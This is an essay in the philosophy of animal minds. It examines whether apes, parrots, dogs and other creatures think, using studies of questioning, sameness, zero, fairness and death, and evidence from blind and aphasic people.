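Terrace compared Nim with children, and his critics say he drew the wrong conclusion. In *The role of dialogue in the ontogeny and phylogeny of early symbol combinations*, Gillespie-Lynch, Greenfield and colleagues (2011) compared how a bonobo, a chimpanzee and human learners combined symbols. They argue that imitating a partner and building an utterance together belong to a stage of development, and so do not separate apes from humans. Small children also rely on what an adult has just said.

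George adopts the answer Noam Chomsky had already given to a similar claim about Washoe. Chomsky argued that we know a two-year-old's scraps of speech are the beginnings of language only because of what she says at five. An adult who reads meaning into them is probably right, because the child later says such things unmistakably. Nobody can check an ape's utterances this way if they stay short. The argument seems right, but it shows only that the same two-word remark is better evidence in a child than in a chimpanzee, without showing that the chimpanzee meant any less by it.

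Upbringing complicates the comparison. Nim had 60 temporary teachers besides his more permanent ones. The bonobo Panbanisha and the chimpanzee Panpanzee grew up together with caregivers who used gestures and lexigrams during shared routines, much as parents talk to children during meals and play. *Gestural and symbolic development among apes and humans* compared videos of these two apes with videos of a child and found that the apes' communicative gestures were still mainly requests. But the researchers couldn't control exactly what each of the three had seen and heard, and they studied only one individual of each species.

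The other defence is that apes don't ask speculative questions because their surroundings don't interest them, apart from what bears on survival, and not because they lack understanding. George's main reply is that abilities come with a desire to use them. She adds that nearly all human children have a natural wonder, and that where it disappears, something has usually stifled it, such as lack of leisure or the difficulty of learning. Infant apes in these projects have leisure, because their caretakers feed and protect them, so she asks why they don't show the same wonder.

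According to *Contingency in requests of signing*, the captive chimpanzees also depend on their caregivers for many of their needs and often sign to request objects and activities. This dependence alone would raise the share of requests in their signing. But it can't be the whole explanation, because toddlers also need an adult's help to get a drink or go outdoors, and they ask about many other things. Whether an ape that asks no questions is unable to think is a separate issue.

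### A parrot's questions and dogs' buttons

The best single case of an animal asking for information is Alex, an African grey parrot whom Irene Pepperberg trained to name objects, colours, shapes and materials. By one account, which George cites, he asked a student what colour his reflection in a mirror was, and so learned "gray". Another time, when a student was eating a carrot, he asked its name and colour, and learned "carrot" and "orange". Afterwards he used both colour words reliably and sometimes asked for carrots.

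George accepts the story but explains it away. The word "carrot" was useful for getting carrots, and the colours may have interested Alex only because he was in the habit of using words, enjoyed asking and answering, and got a warm response from his trainers whenever he spoke.

Alex's training makes habit a plausible explanation. Pepperberg taught him largely by letting him watch two people question each other about objects, so he had heard "what colour?" asked and answered many times. Still, the case goes beyond anything in the reports of Lana, because he asked about a colour he couldn't yet name, and the name got him nothing in particular. Habit would be a poor explanation if he had gone on asking the colours of things all day, and had asked again whenever a student gave him a nut instead of an answer, but the anecdote doesn't include anything like that.

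A former classmate told George about a parrot that asked "what doing?" while he cleaned its cage. The next time he cleaned it, the parrot said "cleaning cage". George says she would have been more convinced that the parrot wanted knowledge if it had then asked why he was cleaning the cage, or thanked him. Thanking him would hardly show a wish for knowledge, but asking why would have been a real advance on asking what the activity was called.

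More recently, thousands of dog owners have bought soundboards, sets of buttons that each play a recorded word when pressed. A sheepadoodle called Bunny became famous when her owner posted a video of her pressing "who" and "this" in front of a mirror. Amalia Bastos, Federico Rossano and colleagues have since run the first sizeable studies. In one, published in 2024, dogs tended to respond suitably to words for playing and going outside, whether a person said the word or pressed its button, and whoever that person was. So the dogs had learned something about the words and were not merely reading their owners' faces.

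In a companion study from the same year, owners logged the button presses of 152 dogs over 21 months. The dogs combined buttons in ways that neither chance nor copying their owners could explain, and typical pairs were "outside" with "potty" and "food" with "water". The buttons they pressed most were words for things dogs want. The dataset is large but contains very little conversation. As with Nim's combinations, showing that a sequence isn't random doesn't show that the animal used one part to say something about another. Any animal that makes signs all day will sometimes produce a remark by chance. Bunny's question could be one of these, and her owner is more likely to post it than the rest of what she presses.

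### What stops the asking

George gives no figure for regular conversation, but Michelle Chouinard's *Children's Questions* (2007) gives one for children. Chouinard analysed recordings of four children talking with adults, made when the children were between about one and five years old. They asked more than a hundred questions an hour on average. Over two thirds of these were requests for information, and the rest had other purposes, such as getting permission or attention. When an adult's answer didn't contain the information, the children tended to keep asking.

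In *Preschoolers' Search for Explanatory Information Within Adult–Child Conversation* (2009), Brandy Frazier, Susan Gelman and Henry Wellman studied how children react to different answers to their questions. They examined transcripts of six children talking at home, then used toys, storybooks and videos to prompt 42 preschoolers to ask questions in a laboratory. When an answer explained something, the children tended to agree or ask a further question. When it explained nothing, they were more likely to repeat the original question or offer their own explanation. Parents sometimes suspect that a child who keeps asking "why?" only wants to keep the talk going, but such a child should have been content with either kind of answer.

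*Contingency in requests of signing chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes)* reports an experiment on how Washoe and four other chimpanzees reacted when a human partner granted their request, handed over something else, refused, or didn't respond. The chimpanzees mostly stopped signing once they had what they had asked for. In the other three cases, they repeated the request.

Both the children and the chimpanzees persisted and took account of what their partner had done, so neither was just running through a routine. But the chimpanzees stopped when they got what they had requested, while the children dropped a question when they got a reason. The chimpanzee experiment began from requests, so it couldn't have shown them seeking a reason. Researchers could, however, use the same method on the few questions that animals do ask. If a parrot asks the colour of something, the partner can name the colour,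 praise the bird warmly, or give it a nut, and see which of these stops it asking.

An animal shouldn't have to ask a hundred questions an hour, the rate Chouinard found in children, to count as thinking. In a 2013 study, Mary Gauvain and her colleagues found that children of three and five in Belize, Kenya, Nepal and Samoa asked for information often enough, but rarely asked why compared with the mostly American children in earlier research. Nobody would conclude that they think less. How often children ask for reasons seems to depend a good deal on whether adults welcome it. The same might be true of apes, though no project has yet produced one that asks for reasons at all.

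### Curiosity without thought

The premise that sense knowledge serves present needs has been in doubt since at least 1953, when Robert Butler reported that rhesus monkeys shut in an opaque box learned which of two coloured doors to push, and kept pushing it, when the only reward was a half-minute view of the laboratory outside. He later found that they worked harder to see another monkey or a moving toy train than to see an empty chamber.

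A defender of Aquinas could say that looking around is useful in the long run, since a monkey that knows its surroundings finds more food and avoids more predators. That is no doubt why monkeys like to look, but the same explanation applies to human curiosity, which presumably also helped our ancestors survive. Butler's monkeys are a counterexample if "present needs" means what the animal is after at the moment. If the phrase covers everything that has ever helped a species survive, people's conversations may well serve present needs too.

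Other animals want information that they can't use. In a 2009 study, Ethan Bromberg-Martin and Okihide Hikosaka gave two thirsty monkeys a choice between coloured targets. If a monkey chose one target, it saw a symbol that showed whether the drink of water due in a few seconds would be large or small. If it chose the other, the symbol was unrelated to the size of the drink. The choice had no effect on the water, yet both monkeys soon preferred the informative target. Some of the brain cells that respond when monkeys expect water also responded when they expected information about it.

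These monkeys are a weaker case than Butler's. The information they chose was about their next drink, and association may explain the choice. A symbol that always comes before a large drink becomes attractive in itself, while one that does not predict the drink's size never does. Jessica Stagner and Thomas Zentall reported in 2010 that pigeons preferred an option that led to food only 20 per cent of the time to one that led to food 50 per cent of the time, provided that a colour signalled in advance whether food was coming. Association seems a better explanation of that preference than a desire for knowledge.

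George could accept all of this and change the premise. The monkeys wanted to see a particular room or learn the size of a particular drink, which a creature can want without grasping a universal. Wanting to know why something happened is different. "He's crying because he fell" satisfies a child only if she takes it that falling generally hurts people. In *Do Chimpanzees Seek Explanations?* (2001), Daniel Povinelli and Sarah Dunphy-Lelii tested for this kind of curiosity without using words. They taught chimpanzees and preschool children to stand blocks on end, then slipped in one that looked like the others but had a hidden weight that always made it fall over. Many of the children turned it over or felt the underside, as if looking for the cause. The chimpanzees kept trying to stand it up.

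The sample was small, and a chimpanzee might wonder about the block without searching it as a child would. Even so, the experiment tests for a better sign of thought than disinterest.

George comes close to granting this. Two chimpanzees, Sherman and Austin, had learned to sort objects, and then the lexigrams for them, into foods and tools. She explains the sorting by association, since edible things go in one bin and inedible things in the other, and each lexigram calls up its object. (Sherman classed a sponge as food, but he used to suck juice out of sponges and swallow bits of them.) She writes that if a chimpanzee met an unfamiliar object and asked, unprompted, whether it could be used to accomplish some task, perhaps one would have to concede that the chimpanzee can think. But that is a practical question. It would impress her because of what the chimpanzee had to understand in order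 to ask it, even if the chimpanzee wanted a tool for catching termites.

### Talking to keep company

The remaining step, from knowledge-seeking talk to thought, assumes that people who chat about useless things are seeking or sharing knowledge. In 1923 the anthropologist Bronisław Malinowski described a great deal of talk as "phatic communion", speech that creates ties between people by the mere exchange of words. Robin Dunbar argued in the 1990s that language replaced grooming, which monkeys and apes use to keep up their friendships, once human groups became too large for everyone to groom everyone else. He and his students listened to conversations in public places and found that people spent about two thirds of their talking time on social matters.

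If he is right, the friends discussing the woman with the coffee cans may mainly be keeping up their friendship. George explains Chantek's remark in the kitchen in much the same way. In that case, most small talk would fail George's own test.

Talk can, however, both bond people and inform them. Dunbar argues, in part, that gossip lets people keep track of friends and cheats they haven't seen for themselves, which it can do only if it carries news. The linguist Jean-Louis Dessalles has argued that people give information away because listeners value it and think better of whoever supplies it. On either account, talk serves a social purpose by being informative.

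Children's questions are harder to explain by a wish for company, because children in the studies turned down friendly answers. A three-year-old who asks why the ice has gone from her cup, and hears "well, it just has, sweetheart", has got her mother's attention and a kind word. If she asks again, or suggests that somebody drank it, she wanted something else. Hume could still say that she expects things to stay where they were out of habit, that the missing ice upset this expectation, and that "it melted" satisfies her because it fits another habit. But the same child will also ask about crying babies and dead birds, and will know each time whether she has had an answer. To explain all this, her habits would have to cover what counts as a reason for almost anything, and a child with those habits has most of what George means by thought.

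## Can a creature respond to what cannot be sensed without having the concept?

George's test with words such as "soul" and "rights" relies on the idea that no sense can perceive what these words name. That idea can mean two things, and under one of those meanings the test could use almost any word.

### Two meanings of "non-sensible"

Every universal is non-sensible in the broad meaning of the term. People can see Muffy and the cat next door, but not what it is to be a cat. Under this meaning, "cat", "brown" and "banana" all name something non-sensible, and an ape that signs for a banana has already used such a word.

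In the narrow meaning, a notion is non-sensible only if its particular instances cannot be sensed either. This excludes "cat", since anyone can see a particular cat such as Muffy. It includes "soul", because nobody has ever seen one. It also includes "right", because anyone can see a tenant, her flat and her lease, but nobody can sense her right to stay there.

George's test needs the narrow meaning. She wants to find out whether an animal grasps universals, and "cat" expresses a universal just as much as "justice" does. But an animal might learn a sign for cats by association alone, because a trainer can show it cats while teaching the sign, whereas the trainer has nothing to show it when teaching "soul".

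Justice is a less clear case than the soul. People in court can see and hear a judge deliver an unjust verdict. They can't see the injustice, but it often comes with things they can see, such as a weeping defendant or an angry crowd, and a creature could learn to respond to those. So the narrow meaning covers both souls, which are hidden altogether, and features like injustice, which belong to visible people and events. Animals respond to quite a few features of this kind.

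### Avicenna's sheep

The Persian philosopher Avicenna (Ibn Sīnā), who died in 1037, asked how a sheep knows to run from a wolf. It sees the wolf's shape and colour, but not its hostility. According to Encyclopaedia Iranica's *Avicenna vi*, his sheep runs the first time it sees a wolf, so it can't be remembering an earlier attack. He concluded that it perceives the hostility by its estimative power. The encyclopaedia describes this power as apparently his own innovation. However, Kenny's *Ibn-Sīnā and Thomas Aquinas on the Inner Senses* quotes a line from al-Fārābī, who died before Avicenna was born, that already mentions the sheep, the wolf and the power.

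In the passage that Kenny translates, Avicenna distinguishes hostility from qualities that we can sense but are not sensing at the moment. When we see something yellow and judge that it is honey and therefore sweet, we are not tasting the sweetness, but we could. Of the two, only hostility is non-sensible in the narrow meaning, because by its nature it cannot be sensed.

Aquinas reused the example and added a bird, which gathers straw because it is useful for a nest, not because it is pleasant to touch or look at. He granted that the estimative power resembles the intellect in knowing things the senses can't perceive, though less perfectly.

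Yet Avicenna and Aquinas both counted it among the senses. Avicenna's reason, in Kenny's translation, is that its judgement always concerns a particular thing and remains bound up with images. Aquinas gave another reason in his commentary on *On the Soul*, quoted in Aquinas Online's *Estimative Sense*. He says a sheep knows its lamb only as something to suckle and grass only as something to eat, and by instinct it doesn't notice things that have no bearing on what it does or undergoes. Kenny says the sheep perceives the wolf as harmful but doesn't perceive that the wolf is harmful. To perceive that, it would need a proposition, which it could also doubt, deny or apply to a wolf that threatened somebody else.

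Thomists have therefore accepted for centuries that a creature without intellect can respond to something non-sensible in the narrow meaning. Such a creature could then pass George's test. Suppose a trainer makes the sign for "danger" whenever an ape is frightened. Danger has no colour or smell, but the ape could learn the sign by linking it to its own fear. Tatu might have learned "friend", her sign for the maintenance man, by linking it to people she was pleased to see.

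George avoids the worst of this problem by choosing "soul" and "rights", since animals have no obvious feeling that goes with either. The estimative power would help little with such words. Avicenna thought it even misleads people into denying the existence of anything they can't imagine. But some animals seem to respond to features that are harder to explain than danger, and if they do so by thinking, George's conclusion about them is wrong.

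### Sameness

Two green keys are the same colour, but sameness is a relation between them and can't be seen in either key alone. Pepperberg tested whether Alex, the grey parrot who had asked about the carrot, could respond to such relations. She showed him two objects, sometimes ones he had never seen before, and asked "What's same?" or "What's different?" He had to answer with the word for colour, shape or material. George reports from a later summary that Alex was right 82 to 85 per cent of the time, when guessing would have given him 33 per cent.

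George explains his success by association. The senses can detect that two colours match, so a bird that sees enough matching pairs can learn to link them with the word "same". When several features vary at once, it has to pay closer attention, but it can still see that both objects are green and that only one is made of wood.

This explains how Alex noticed the match, but it explains his answers less well. "Colour" was the right answer for two green objects, for two red ones and, when he was asked what was different, for a red object and a green one. So the word didn't go with any particular appearance. The simplest explanation is probably that Alex had spent years answering "What colour?" with one set of words and "What shape?" with another, and had linked "colour" to the first set. This is still association, but it links words with other words as well as with things.

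In 2016 Antone Martinho and Alex Kacelnik found a response to sameness in animals with almost no experience. They let newly hatched ducklings follow a moving pair of objects, which either matched or differed in shape or colour. Ducklings normally imprint on the first moving thing they see, and follow it as they would their mother. The experimenters then offered two pairs of new objects, one pair matching and the other not. A duckling that had followed two balls might have to choose between two pyramids and two different blocks. About two thirds of the ducklings preferred the pair with the relation they had imprinted on, though nobody had rewarded them.

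Martinho and Kacelnik called this abstract conceptual reasoning. A simpler possibility is that the ducklings responded to how varied the pair looked. Michael Young and Edward Wasserman had found in the 1990s that pigeons seem to do this. They trained pigeons to tell displays of sixteen identical icons from displays of sixteen different ones, then tested them with fewer icons. The birds became less accurate, mainly because they started treating small displays of different icons as "same". A creature that understood "different" should have had no trouble with two different icons, but one that responded to variety could mistake them for "same", because two icons contain much less variety than sixteen. An animal can see variety, just as it can see that a carpet is patterned.

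Nobody has shown that variety explains everything the ducklings did. But they responded to sameness within days of hatching, so this ability seems to require very little, and it would be odd to treat it as a sign of intellect in a parrot.

### Nothing at all

Avicenna's followers and Aquinas's would classify number differently. *Avicenna on Grasping Mathematical Concepts* (Zarepour 2021) explains that, for Avicenna, every existing mathematical object is a non-sensible attribute of some physical thing, and the estimative power can perceive it. Kenny's account of Aquinas lists number, with shape and motion, among the features that more than one outer sense perceives directly. On either view, an animal could respond to three dots without having an intellect. A response to zero is harder to explain, because there are no dots for the animal to perceive.

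In 2018, Scarlett Howard and her colleagues trained honeybees to fly to whichever of two cards showed fewer black shapes, rewarding right choices with sugar water and punishing wrong ones with bitter quinine. They then offered the bees a blank card, which the bees had not seen in training, alongside a card with shapes. The bees chose the blank card roughly 60 to 70 per cent of the time. They did better when the other card had more shapes, just as people find it easier to say which of two numbers is smaller when the numbers are far apart. The team concluded that the bees had placed the absence of shapes at the lower end of a scale of numbers.

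The bees may not have been using number. In 2021 HaDi MaBouDi and colleagues trained bees on the kind of cards used in such studies, then separated the number of shapes from other features that usually increase with it, such as total edge length. The bees had learned the other features. A simple computer model that processed only those features also reproduced results that other researchers had taken as signs of counting. A blank card has no edges, so a bee that had learned to prefer less edge would choose it without any notion of zero.

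Alex is a better case. Pepperberg had taught him to say "none" when two objects had nothing in common or no differences. Years later, in a study she published with Jesse Gordon in 2005, he was looking at a tray of coloured blocks in groups of two, three and six. When the trainer asked which colour there were three of, he kept answering "five". Eventually the trainer asked which colour there were five of, and he said "none".

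He had learned to say "none" for a missing similarity and now used it for a missing quantity. Association can also explain this if he had linked the word to looking for something and failing to find it, but the link has to be to such failures in general. Applying a word to a new kind of case without training is at least part of what people do with a concept.

### Unequal pay

Unfairness looks much closer to what George has in mind. In 2003 Sarah Brosnan and Frans de Waal reported an experiment in which female brown capuchin monkeys had to return a small stone to an experimenter to get a piece of cucumber. When a neighbouring monkey also got cucumber, the monkeys refused to trade or rejected the food about one time in twenty. They refused nearly half the time when the neighbour got a grape for the same work, and about four times in five when she got the grape for doing nothing. Some threw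 the cucumber away.

The simpler explanation is that a monkey who sees a grape hopes for one and is disappointed by cucumber. The experimenters tried to rule this out by putting grapes in an empty cage next door. Refusals also increased in that condition, but they faded during the session, while refusals with a neighbour present did not. Later research favoured the disappointment explanation. In a 2017 study, Jan Engelmann and colleagues found that chimpanzees were more likely to reject poor food when a person handed it out than when a machine did. Whether another chimpanzee was getting something better mattered much less. They suggested that the chimpanzees were disappointed in the person, who could have treated them better.

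In a 2024 meta-analysis, Oded Ritov, Engelmann and two colleagues reanalysed data from 23 studies of this type, covering 18 species. They found no evidence that animals, including primates, reject a reward because somebody else gets a better one. This removes most of the support for the popular conclusion that monkeys have a sense of fairness. It doesn't rule out that some animals mind, since a hungry animal might object and eat anyway.

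Even a solid result would have shown only that monkeys dislike getting less than their neighbours. Someone who thinks unequal rewards are unfair should think so even when she gets the better one. Brosnan and colleagues reported in 2010 that chimpanzees refused grapes somewhat more often when a partner got only carrot, but this is weak evidence that they care about justice. In 2015 Peter Blake, Katherine McAuliffe and colleagues let pairs of children in seven societies accept or reject unequal divisions of treats. In all seven, children rejected divisions that gave them less than their partner, at least by middle childhood. Only older children also rejected divisions that gave them more, and in only three of the societies.

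### Death

Nobody can see that a corpse will never get up again, yet ants respond to dead nestmates by carrying them to a refuse pile. In 1958 Edward O. Wilson and colleagues found that ants do this in response to chemicals that build up in a decaying body, particularly oleic acid. When the researchers dabbed oleic acid on live ants, nestmates carried them out even though they struggled. The live ants walked back and were carried out again until they had cleaned themselves.

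The ants track death well enough for life in a colony, where their response is almost always right because hardly anything except a corpse smells of oleic acid in that way. The experiment separates the smell from death and so shows that the ants were responding to the smell. It also shows that they had no way of noticing the mistake, even when the ant they were carrying was alive and kicking in their jaws.

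Susana Monsó, a Spanish philosopher, argues in *Playing Possum* (2024) that other animals do much better than this. She proposes a minimal concept of death, which an animal has if it understands that a dead individual no longer does what living ones of its kind do, and that this is permanent. It needn't know that everything dies, or that it will die itself. A concept this modest doesn't require language, and a predator that kills every few days has plenty of chances to acquire it.

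One of Monsó's best arguments concerns the Virginia opossum. When a predator corners it, the opossum goes limp, lets its tongue hang out, drools and gives off a foul smell, while its breathing and heartbeat slow. Monsó argues that such a thorough imitation of a corpse would have evolved only if the opossum's predators could recognise a corpse.

This shows that predators respond to many signs of death, but perhaps not that any one predator puts them together. One animal might lose interest in prey that has stopped moving, and another might dislike the smell of rotting meat. An opossum that has to deal with both would benefit from displaying both signs, and only a human observer would combine them into the idea of a corpse. The display also doesn't show that predators understand death as permanent. A fox that leaves a limp opossum alone may only have concluded that it isn't good to eat.

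Field observations are no easier to interpret. Dora Biro and colleagues reported in 2010 that two chimpanzee mothers at Bossou in Guinea carried the bodies of their dead infants for 19 and 68 days, until the bodies had dried into mummies. The mothers might not have understood that the infants were dead, or they might have understood and been unable to let go, as bereaved people sometimes are.

In 1991 Colin Allen and Marc Hauser proposed an experiment in which a monkey mother would hear recorded cries of her dead infant. A mother who merely responds to cries should go and look, but one who understands that her infant is dead might react very differently, because it should no longer be able to cry. The experiment would be cruel, but it has the right design because the sound would be the same as before the death, so only what the mother understood could change her response.

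### What having the concept adds

Adler drew a similar distinction for shapes. Rats can learn to respond in the same way to triangles of many sizes and kinds, which suggests that they grasp a universal. In *Intellect* (Adler, 2020, reprinted from his 1990 book), he replies that they have only a "perceptual abstraction", a disposition to treat similar-looking things alike. A person with the concept can also recognise a single shape as a triangle, and can think about what triangles are when none are around.

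The first half of this reply is doubtful, since a trained rat will respond to a single triangle. But the second half points to a real difference. The rat can use its ability only when a triangle appears, whereas someone who has the concept can work out with her eyes shut that cutting a square along its diagonal makes two triangles.

The difference is easier to see with a word like "unjust". An animal or a child might begin by responding to something related that can be sensed, such as getting a smaller share than somebody else.

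A girl who first says "that's not fair" about unequal shares of cake will later say it about a teacher who keeps the whole class in because one boy threw a shoe. This is unfair because everyone gets the same punishment, though only the boy threw the shoe. A creature that tracked unequal shares would not object to this, and might start objecting if the teacher let everyone but the boy go home. The girl is applying the notion of fairness to a new kind of case, which in some ways looks like the opposite of the old one.

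She can also draw inferences. If the punishment was unjust, then the others didn't deserve it, the teacher owes them something, and it would have been just as unjust in the class next door. It doesn't follow that the teacher broke a school rule. It also doesn't follow that anyone minded, because people can get so used to bad treatment that they stop complaining. Someone who had learned "unjust" as a label for angry faces would wrongly conclude that someone minded.

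Then it rains on her birthday, and she says that isn't fair either. Her father answers that nobody decided it, so it is only bad luck. If she accepts this, she has corrected a misuse of the word, and next week she may correct her little brother when he says it about losing at snap. Wilson's ants could not do anything like this. In *Why is the Sheep afraid of the Wolf*, Perler asks whether Avicenna's sheep could conclude that a shepherd has tamed this wolf, which now means to protect it. A sheep can get used to a large dog that lives with the flock, but losing its fear over several weeks because nothing happens is different from finding out that it was mistaken. If the sheep found out, it should stop being afraid at once, and perhaps start worrying when the wolf went away.

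Finally, people dispute where injustice begins and ends, for example whether it is unjust that some children inherit houses. In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle observed that everyone thinks a just distribution should follow merit, but democrats take merit to be free birth, oligarchs wealth or good family, and supporters of aristocracy excellence. They disagree about many cases but are still arguing about the same subject. Differing responses alone don't amount to such a disagreement, since two smoke alarms with different settings also give different results without disagreeing about what a fire is.

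Someone could object that requiring these abilities favours creatures that talk. Disputing the limits of a word requires words, and so does most of the inference, so a wordless animal would lack the concept of injustice by definition. In 1999 Allen proposed a less demanding standard, under which an animal may have a concept of something if it can tell at least some instances from other things, detect some of its own mistakes in doing so, and improve as a result. The ants fail this standard because they don't reconsider, whatever a struggling nestmate does. Some apes and birds might meet it for death or sameness, and then it would be fair to say they have a simple concept where George sees only association.

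This standard seems right for "danger" and perhaps for "dead", because events can show an animal that it was wrong. An animal that runs from a harmless dog eventually finds that nothing happens. No comparable event corrects someone who thinks a just law is unjust. The law looks the same afterwards, and if anything corrects her, it is a reason somebody gives her. The ability to notice one's own mistakes about notions like justice is therefore hard to separate from the ability to exchange reasons, so George has good grounds for using words to test for such notions.

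### Learning words from other words

Adler held that children learn words like "justice" by description, but few parents ever define "unfair" for a three-year-old.

In 1999 Jane Gillette, Lila Gleitman and colleagues tested how well people can identify words by watching alone. They showed adults silent films of mothers playing with toddlers, with a beep wherever the mother had said a certain word, and asked them to guess the word from several such scenes. The adults guessed about 45 per cent of the nouns correctly but only about 15 per cent of the verbs, and they hardly ever guessed verbs for mental acts such as "think". When the experimenters added the sentences in which the missing verbs had occurred, the adults got about 90 per cent of them right.

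These viewers were adults who already knew the words, so the task was easier for them than for a child. But the comparison shows what the rest of a sentence contributes. After hearing "Daddy thinks that the dog is hungry", a child who knows the other words can tell that thinking is something people do and that what follows is a whole claim, which may be false. She couldn't learn that by looking at Daddy's face. Similarly, "unfair" appears with rules, turns, shares and punishments, and hardly ever with stones or clouds. It appears with "to", because someone suffers the unfairness, and with "because", since people usually have to give reasons for calling something unfair. And when a parent says "It isn't unfair, you had yours yesterday", the child learns that fairness is judged over more than one day.

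Children probably need more than sentences to learn abstract words, though. If they learned them mainly from language, a child with a language disorder should have far more trouble with "justice" than with "table". Marta Ponari, Gabriella Vigliocco and colleagues tested this in 2018 with children who had developmental language disorder, a lasting difficulty in learning language. The children knew fewer words than others their age, but they were not disproportionately worse at abstract ones. The same researchers have found that children tend to learn abstract words with emotional force earlier than neutral ones. A child who has just lost her turn can attach "unfair" to a strong feeling, as the ape can attach "danger" to its fear. What people then say to her extends the word's meaning well beyond that feeling.

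George also points out that languages usually make words for non-sensible things out of words for sensible ones. "Grasp" first named something the hand does, and only later something the mind does, and "spirit" comes from a word for breath. This history fits her theory that every meaningful word leads back to something imaginable. But it doesn't show that each speaker has to start from the sensible meaning, since most people who use "integrity" don't know that it once meant being whole.

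### What blind people know about colour

Colour is the usual example of something that nobody can learn from talk. Aquinas, in *Whether the soul understands all things through innate species*, treats it as obvious that a man born blind can have no knowledge of colours. He used this against Plato to show that we aren't born with our ideas, and again against Avicenna in a passage that Kenny quotes. John Locke told of a blind man who studied hard to learn what scarlet was and decided it was like the sound of a trumpet. Hayhoe (2018), in *How a blind artist has challenged our understanding of colour*, calls it a fallacy that people born blind have no real idea of colour, and traces this view to Locke and Hume.

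Someone who has never seen can't sense colour, just as nobody can sense justice. But sighted people can check what she says about colour more easily than what she says about justice, so such speakers are a good test of how much people can learn from talk.

Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman's *Language and Experience* (1985) describes their study of a blind girl called Kelli. When told to look up, she reached upwards with her hands, whereas blindfolded sighted children tilted their heads. For her, looking meant exploring by touch, but she knew that it was different for other people. When asked to let her mother see an object, she held it up where her mother could see it, and took account of anything in the way. As she grew older, she also learned that objects have colours and ideas don't, and that she had to ask a sighted person what colour something was.

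In 2019 Judy Kim, Giulia Elli and Marina Bedny of Johns Hopkins University asked 20 adults blind from birth, and two groups of sighted people, about the appearance of animals. The tasks included ordering animals by size and sorting them by shape, skin texture and colour. The blind and sighted participants largely agreed, except about colour. That exception would be surprising if blind people simply remembered what others had told them, because sighted people find colour the easiest to put into words. It is easier, for example, to say that elephants are grey than to describe their shape. The pattern of mistakes suggested that the blind participants were working out an animal's appearance from what kind of animal it was and where it lived. A bat is a mammal, so it probably has fur, and it flies, so it is probably shaped something like a bird.

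In a 2021 study, Kim, Bedny and colleagues found that blind people were less likely than sighted people to say that bananas are yellow or stop signs red, but agreed with them about which things would share a colour. Both groups judged that two bananas probably match because their colour depends on the kind of fruit they are, that two stop signs match because their colour serves a purpose, and that two cars may well differ. The blind participants made similar judgements about invented objects that nobody had ever described to them, and their explanations resembled those of the sighted.

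Locke's blind man tried to find out what scarlet is like to see, and he failed. The participants in these studies presumably don't know that either, but they have most of what the girl has with "unjust". They can apply colour words to new kinds of case, draw inferences from them and give reasons. They can't track colour, since none of them could pick out the red shirt in a drawer without help. The sheep can track hostility, since it picks out the wolf immediately, but it can do nothing else with what it has noticed.

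If people can have much of a concept without being able to track what it is about, then failure to respond to something, like success, doesn't show whether an animal has the concept. But these blind speakers had touch, hearing and the rest of a human body. They knew from handling things that two objects can match in one respect and differ in another, and that only some features of an object matter to its use. By George's standard, their colour words lead back to something imaginable, even if it isn't a colour. Their success shows that talk can make up for a missing sense in someone who has others.

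## Can behaviour settle whether a creature understands?

A trained pigeon can peck the red disc in a row of coloured ones, and a woman blind from birth can't point to it, but nobody concludes that the pigeon understands "red" better than she does. A test of understanding based on picking out colours would wrongly pass the pigeon and wrongly fail the woman. A test that rarely makes one of these errors may often make the other.

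Suppose, for illustration, that half of all thinking species would eventually converse for the sake of knowledge if given signs or a keyboard, and that one unthinking species in a hundred would appear to. Someone who starts with even odds that dolphins think should raise them to fifty to one in favour if dolphins pass this test. If they fail, she should still put the chance that they think at about one in three, because half of thinking species would fail too. Failure would be much stronger evidence against thinking if she had reason to expect nearly every thinking species to converse.

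### Would a thinker have to talk?

George argues from her rule that abilities come with a desire to use them. After a lecture, somebody asked her how she knew that an ape looking in a mirror wasn't wondering about the meaning of life. Her answer is that apes that have learned signs have had plenty of chances to ask people such questions, but they only ask for bananas. She quotes Chomsky, who thought it would be something of a biological miracle if another species had a capacity as useful as human language but never used it until people taught it to. He compared this to finding a species of bird that could fly but had never thought of doing so.

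The comparison is persuasive partly because wings take a lot of energy to grow. A bird that never flew would do better without them, so we don't expect to find large, working wings that go unused. But some abilities are by-products of others and can go unused for a very long time. Writing is only about five thousand years old, yet children whose grandparents had no writing learn to read at school as other children do, so people must have been able to learn to read for tens of thousands of years before anyone did. Kanzi, the bonobo who picked up the keyboard as an infant, learned more than 300 lexigrams, though no wild bonobo is known to use anything like them, so a small part of what Chomsky said would be a miracle has already happened.

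George could answer that reading is only a new use for seeing, remembering and talking, which people already did. This is a good answer, but a defender of apes can make a similar argument. If apes have concepts, they may use them to find fruit or to keep track of who is friends with whom. The rule would then show that a creature that can think will want to do so, but not that it will want to talk.

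### People without words

A newborn baby fails every test that George, Descartes or Adler proposed, but before their first birthday, babies investigate things that have surprised them. In 2015, Aimee Stahl and Lisa Feigenson reported that eleven-month-olds who had seen a toy appear to pass through a solid wall tended to bang it on a surface, while those who had seen it appear to float in mid-air tended to drop it.

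George would see a child's natural wonder in a baby banging a toy, but she would probably call it practical curiosity if a young ape did the same. She can treat the baby differently only because she knows what babies grow into.

Adults with aphasia, a loss of language caused by brain damage (often a stroke), are a harder test. In 2005 Rosemary Varley and colleagues studied three men with aphasia so severe that they couldn't use grammar to work out who had done what to whom in a sentence like "the man killed the lion". The men could still subtract, and did not confuse 59 minus 13 with 13 minus 59. They could also solve sums with brackets and, when asked for numbers between one and two, keep producing more. In an earlier study, Varley and Michael Siegal had found that one of the men could predict what someone with a mistaken belief would do.

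Evelina Fedorenko, Steven Piantadosi and Edward Gibson combined cases like these with brain scans in *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought* (2024). The brain areas that process language respond little or not at all when healthy people do arithmetic, solve logic problems or work out what somebody else believes.

George can accept all this. She follows Aristotle in holding that images other than words are enough for certain thoughts, and her example of the chef who has run out of ingredients fits these men quite well. Many people with aphasia also draw, point and gesture to communicate, so they still want to converse even though they have lost the means. But Varley's patients had acquired their concepts while they could still talk. Their cases show that thought can continue after language is lost, but leave open whether it could have developed without language.

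Susan Schaller's *A Man Without Words* (1991) describes a man who had never learned a language. Ildefonso was deaf and 27 years old when she met him in a class in Los Angeles, and nobody had ever taught him to sign. At first he copied every sign she made, including her questions. She then stopped addressing him and taught the word "cat" to an imaginary pupil in an empty chair while he watched. After days of this, he suddenly grasped that the sign was a name. He pointed at one thing after another, demanding the name of each, and then he wept.

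The day before he learned the word "cat", Ildefonso would have scored no better than Nim did on Terrace's videotapes, because he only echoed his teacher. He would have been wrongly failed, unless he gained the whole power of thought along with that word. That is hard to believe, because living as an adult without a language had already required a good deal of planning and judgement.

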